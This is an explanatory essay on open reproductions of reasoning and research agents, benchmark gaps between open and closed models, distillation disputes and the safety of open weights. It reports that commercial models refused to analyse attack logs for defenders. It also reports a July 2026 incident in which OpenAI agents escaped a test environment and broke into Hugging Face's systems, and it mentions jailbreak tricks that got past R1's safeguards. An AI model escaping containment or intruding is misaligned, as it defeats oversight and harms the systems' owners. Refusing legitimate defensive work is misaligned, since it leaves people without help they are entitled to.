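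Kapoor and colleagues later ran Hugging Face's agent with 15 models and published the scores in *HF Open Deep Research*. They also tested their own general-purpose agent, built with the same smolagents library. The table shows some of the results on GAIA's validation set, in percent.

| Model | Weights | Hugging Face's agent | Princeton's general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Medium | Closed | 62.8 | – |
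| o4-mini High | Closed | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| o4-mini Low | Closed | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | Closed | 35.8 | 64.2 |
| o3 Medium | Closed | 32.7 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 28.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 24.9 | 30.3 |

With R1, the strongest open reasoning model available when Hugging Face began, the agent scored less than half its score with o1. Most of these results come from single runs, and Claude's two scores show that the agent is a poor fit for some models. Still, neither DeepSeek model came close to 55% in either agent.

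Access to o3 would not have closed the gap by itself. When Kapoor and colleagues ran the released version of o3 in Hugging Face's agent, it scored 32.7%, far below o1. OpenAI had trained its version to browse with the tools it would later use, and a replica built on a general model lacks that training.

### Open models trained for research

Seven months later Alibaba released an open-weight model with that kind of training. The company's Tongyi team describes it in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The model has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token, and it starts from one of Alibaba's Qwen base models. The team trained it in three stages:

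- The team continued the base model's general training on large amounts of synthetic text showing agents plan, reason and choose between actions.
- It then fine-tuned the model on complete research sessions generated by strong open models, keeping only those that passed a strict filter.
- Finally it used a version of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The model practised on the live web and on an offline copy of Wikipedia, which was cheaper and more stable.

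Several details of Alibaba's training match what others had learned from rebuilding R1. The team adopted the higher clipping limit from *DAPO*, dropped problems that the model always or never solved, and left out some failed attempts, such as those that reached the length limit. It concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

The framework around the model is deliberately simple. The model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. For long tasks, it can instead keep a running summary and discard older material, which addresses the kind of overflow that broke Hugging Face's demo. The model calls its tools, including Python, in JSON, so a research agent can evidently do well without writing every action as code.

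Alibaba reported 70.9% on GAIA, averaged over three runs, against 67.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. The difference is small for a test of this size, and a language model graded Alibaba's answers. Alibaba said it used the full validation set, but Wizwand's *Deep Research on GAIA Text-Only*, which collects scores from different sources, lists the same 70.9 under the text-only questions, so there is some doubt about which questions Alibaba used. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, Alibaba's model scored 43.4% and OpenAI's 51.5%. Alibaba reached 58.3% by using more computation to run several agents in parallel and combine their findings. Its model led on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 32.9% to 26.6%, though it answered only the text questions.

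General open-weight models had improved too. In the same report, Zhipu's GLM 4.5 scored 66.0% on GAIA and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 63.1%, both in a simple loop of thinking and tool use. By September 2025, models from other laboratories had made it practical to swap in an open model, as Roucher had said someone could.

Smaller open agents have continued to gain. In Wizwand's list for April 2026, REDSearcher, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for search, scored 80.1% on the text-only questions, ahead of GPT-5 at 76.4% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 at 75.1%. DR-Venus, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 65.4%. The testers may have used different tools and graders, and none of these scores is directly comparable with Hugging Face's 55.15%, which included questions with images. The list shows small open agents level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, but not how they compare with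 the newest closed models.

GAIA also does not test much of what people pay for. OpenAI gave its agent a visual browser in July 2025, which Hugging Face had named as its own next step, and in February 2026 let users connect the agent to other apps and restrict it to sites they trust. GAIA's fixed questions with short answers do not test those features, or whether a long report is accurate and well sourced.

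## 2025 to 2026: Delangue's argument and the dispute over how capabilities spread

Delangue said little about the two projects while they were making news. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025) quoted the engineer Elie Bakouch, and other coverage relied on Tunstall, Wolf and Roucher. Delangue's best-documented remark from those weeks is a late January 2025 post that called open-source AI "the tide that lifts all boats". AI News' *DeepSeek #1 on US App Store, Nvidia stock tanks -17%* (2025), a machine-written digest of social media, listed the post under the general debate about DeepSeek and did not connect it to Open-R1.

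His colleagues made the specific claims. Bakouch told TechCrunch that opening up all of R1 was about "unlocking its potential" as well as transparency. Tunstall told Meyer in early February that Hugging Face would demonstrate the whole method, from datasets to finished models, within a few weeks. That was too optimistic, since Open-R1 never announced a result for its third step. Tunstall also expected companies to distill R1's traces into smaller models for their own products, which he welcomed because he did not see open research as zero-sum.

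### Delangue's case in 2026

By the summer of 2026 Delangue was arguing for open AI on American television and then at the United Nations. His main concern, as Begeek's *Pourquoi l'IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer* (2026) summarised it in July, is that if four or five companies own the models, they also control how people use them and much of the industry that depends on them. He thinks openness matters even more for robots than for chatbots, because a robot at home sees a family's daily life.

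He made the same argument at the UN Security Council in September, at a meeting where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke. According to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), he said the critical risk was less the raw power of AI models than the fact that a handful of private companies held them. He also wanted companies to publish full logs whenever an agent escapes from a test environment. Goodtech is a French site that favours open source, and it mostly paraphrased the speech, so some of the sharper wording may be its own.

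Delangue also thinks secrecy slows research. He told CNBC in August that Chinese laboratories build on each other's published work while the big American ones are "building in silos" (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). If he is right, closed laboratories are each paying for many of the same experiments. The attempts to rebuild R1 support him on this point. DeepSeek's first report left out the clipping limit, ByteDance found a setting that worked and published it, and Alibaba used it in its research agent within six months. OpenAI had presumably solved similar problems in 2024, but nobody outside the company could learn from its solutions.

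His evidence that China is winning is weaker. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, more than any other country's. But the leading American models are not available to download, so the figure shows which country leads in open models and is little evidence of which has the best models overall. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* also found that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent had each increased their releases on the site eight- or ninefold. Delangue considers American dependence on Chinese open models a problem, and thinks the solution is to release more open models outside China.

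The argument suits Delangue's business, because Hugging Face makes its money from hosting open models. About half of the Fortune 500 use it. Delangue says many companies start by paying per use for a closed model, then look for an open one when their bills grow.

Delangue also stands to gain from a sale. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, with about $11.9 billion in cash for shareholders and up to $1 billion in stock to keep employees, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l'IA open source* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Hugging Face had approached Nvidia, a year after turning down a $500 million investment from it. Huang promised that the site would stay open to everyone and would not require Nvidia chips. Nvidia benefits from open models because people who run them need computing power.

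Huang resigned on 12 November. Delangue called it a sad day and said he would fight for open-source AI harder than ever. The purchase was still pending review by the US Justice Department, although Goodtech had described Hugging Face as already bought. None of this makes Delangue wrong, and he held these views long before the sale. But he is not neutral on whether governments should restrict open models, and in July both companies backed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them prematurely.

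### Rebuilding or borrowing

Hugging Face's two projects relied on other companies' models for the hardest part, though they are often cited as proof that outsiders can quickly rebuild closed systems. Open-R1's finished model was trained on traces from R1, and Open Deep Research got its best score using OpenAI's own o1.

Wolf made a different claim for Open-R1 in March 2025, telling Tech Brew in *What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers* that the team had wanted to test whether DeepSeek's claims were true, and "pretty quickly we saw that, yeah, they are true". By then Hugging Face had confirmed that the distilled models scored roughly what DeepSeek reported, and that R1's traces could train a good small model. It had not repeated the reinforcement learning, and could not check the training cost or the source of DeepSeek's data. That same month, Open-Reasoner-Zero and ByteDance's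 DAPO provided better evidence for DeepSeek's central claim by each improving a base model through reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces.

The origin of the data matters because OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on o1's outputs, against OpenAI's terms of use. If so, R1 relied partly on o1, and its quick arrival is weaker evidence of how easily others can build a reasoning model from scratch. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have collected full traces from o1 the way Hugging Face did from R1, though it could still have collected answers.

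DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It accepted that the base model's training text, taken from the web, would have included some of those models' output. Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe worked well enough without such examples. That is a reasonable reading, although the replications cannot rule out that DeepSeek used them.

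In February 2026 Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and it attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. The counts come from Anthropic's own monitoring, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek equal less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used for its distilled models, so they could help with a particular skill but would be a small part of a large model's training.

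Tighter limits on access would probably slow followers somewhat, but unevenly. The s1 project achieved a good part of the improvement with only 1,000 examples from R1, and no company could reliably spot so few requests among its ordinary traffic. DeepSeek's much better distilled models needed hundreds of times as many examples, and a company could much more easily notice someone collecting that many from its service. The limits would hurt small developers most, because their models depend on distillation, while a company able to train a very large model has other ways to improve it.

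The limits also become much less effective once a good open model exists. After January 2025, nobody needed o1's hidden reasoning to train a small model, because R1's was free to collect and DeepSeek allowed it. By October 2026, this had raised a legal question. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a US Department of Homeland Security order that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement. They find it unclear whether the order also covers models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and mention Nvidia's Nemotron family. The same question would arise for any model trained on Open-R1's datasets, which consist largely of text generated by R1.

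### How far behind are the followers?

In a May 2025 talk, *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, Tunstall put R1 about four months after o1. The gap is about four months if counted from September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, but only about one month if counted from December, the date of the version DeepSeek used for comparison. Neither date shows how long OpenAI had the model before first releasing it, or when DeepSeek began its own work.

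Tunstall also showed the gap between open and closed models shrinking from about a year to about two months on a chatbot ranking. People make that ranking by choosing the better of two answers, so a pleasant style can improve a model's position, as can ability. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek-V3 was close in performance to American models that were seven to ten months older.

Two estimates from late 2026 use benchmark scores instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long for cybersecurity alone.

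The two estimates are compatible, because a model can be close to the best on average and further behind in one field. Epoch AI also published its figure on 16 October, a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and nearly three weeks before anyone could download the weights. Both estimates compare models that the public can use, so they understate the gap if a company keeps its strongest model to itself.

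The delay also depends on what the follower has to match and how much it publishes:

| What followers matched | Follower | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| o1's mathematics scores, with open weights | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months from the first o1, 1 month from the version compared |
| Deep Research's GAIA score, with open weights | Tongyi DeepResearch, September 2025 | 7 months |
| o1's score on AIME 2024, with data and code published | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, December 2025 | 15 months from the first o1, 12 months from the version compared |
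| Closed models' overall benchmark scores, with open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Closed models' cybersecurity scores, with open weights | Best open-weight models, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The table omits the 24 hours that Hugging Face gave itself for Open Deep Research because the agent did not match OpenAI's score. Ai2's model, in the third row, comes closest to Open-R1's goal. It took much longer than R1 itself, partly because few organisations attempt fully open training. It was also much smaller than R1 and arrived when better methods were available, so the row shows when someone did it, not the earliest date at which someone could have.

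### Chips

In the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that R1 had arrived quickly because of temporary conditions. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and companies were still spending little on it, so anyone with a strong base model could make large gains cheaply. He expected this to end as the leaders spent more. He also argued that efficiency gains would not help followers catch up, because companies use the savings to train better models. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that American export controls would then determine whether Chinese companies could build it too.

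DeepSeek's later figures fit the first part of Amodei's argument. R1's reinforcement learning and data made up only about 5% of the total cost when V3's final training run is included. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and sells closed models, so he too has an interest in the outcome.

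Critics of the controls replied that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient, so the controls had helped create the competitor they were meant to hold back. This is hard to test without knowing what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. Delangue instead attributes China's progress to shared research. In August 2026 he said he would not be surprised if Chinese laboratories led at the frontier by the end of that year or during 2027.

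Raschka's estimate doesn't clearly support either man. American closed models still led in early December 2026, but a Chinese company was only about three months behind, nearly two years after Amodei predicted that the leaders would soon be hard to follow. If the gap is small because Chinese laboratories are training on the outputs of American models, as Anthropic alleges, it is weaker evidence of how many chips those laboratories would need on their own.

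Open-R1 shows that chips are not the only limit. Hugging Face generated its mathematics traces on as many chips as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, and its H100s are the less restricted version of DeepSeek's H800s. Yet it did not reproduce even DeepSeek's smaller reinforcement learning experiment. It had the chips, at least for a few days, but lacked a tested recipe, good problems and perhaps enough staff time. At the scale of millions of chips that Amodei was writing about, a lack of money and hardware would stop nearly everyone before those other shortages mattered.

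### Does the spread make people safer?

The case against releasing a model's weights starts from the fact that nobody can take them back. The developer of a closed model can fix dangerous flaws, watch for misuse and close abusers' accounts, but has no such control over copies of released weights. Users can also train the safeguards out, often with a small number of examples, and run the model where nobody else sees their requests. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) titled one section of *On DeepSeek's r1* "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

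R1's safeguards were weak to begin with. Meyer reported independent tests in which common wording tricks got around them, after which the model could produce potential malware or help with fraud and bioterrorism. Such tricks also work on closed models, so these tests alone are not an argument against open weights. But the developer of a closed model can respond to a new trick for all its users at once.

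Delangue answers with the example of a July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial American models, but the models refused because the logs contained working attack code and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. "We defended ourselves with an open model," Delangue told CBS, in an interview that Stan quotes.

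The case is good evidence that safeguards can fail defenders when they most need help. It also weakens the assumption that keeping weights private contains dangerous abilities, since the intruders were a closed developer's own models. But it is a single incident, and accounts differ on what GLM 5.2 did. Goodtech says it directed the response to the attack, whereas Stan describes the narrower job of analysing logs.

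A closed developer could also fix this problem by checking who its customers are and relaxing safeguards for security teams. But those teams would need approval before an attack, and small organisations might never apply or qualify. Delangue would add that a defender should not need permission from a competitor, or from the company whose agents caused the trouble. His case is harder to make because Hugging Face needed a model that would work with live attack code without refusing, and an open model that does this for defenders will also do it for criminals.

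The length of the delay affects the safety argument. If closed models are six or seven months ahead in cybersecurity, defenders with access to them have about that long to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly skilled model. This helps a large software company more than a hospital that takes a year to install updates. This benefit also depends on closed developers letting defenders use the models' cybersecurity skills, which Delangue says they failed to do.

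Moonshot tried a middle course with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore failed twice as many tasks as it would have without the removal, but kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor.

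Removing the material should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a clever request cannot bring out knowledge the model never learned. Someone with the weights could still train the model on attack material from elsewhere. The model also evidently kept much of the skill, probably because breaking into a computer takes the same programming and reasoning as ordinary software work. A model that scores 81% could very likely have helped Hugging Face read its logs, but it could also help an intruder.
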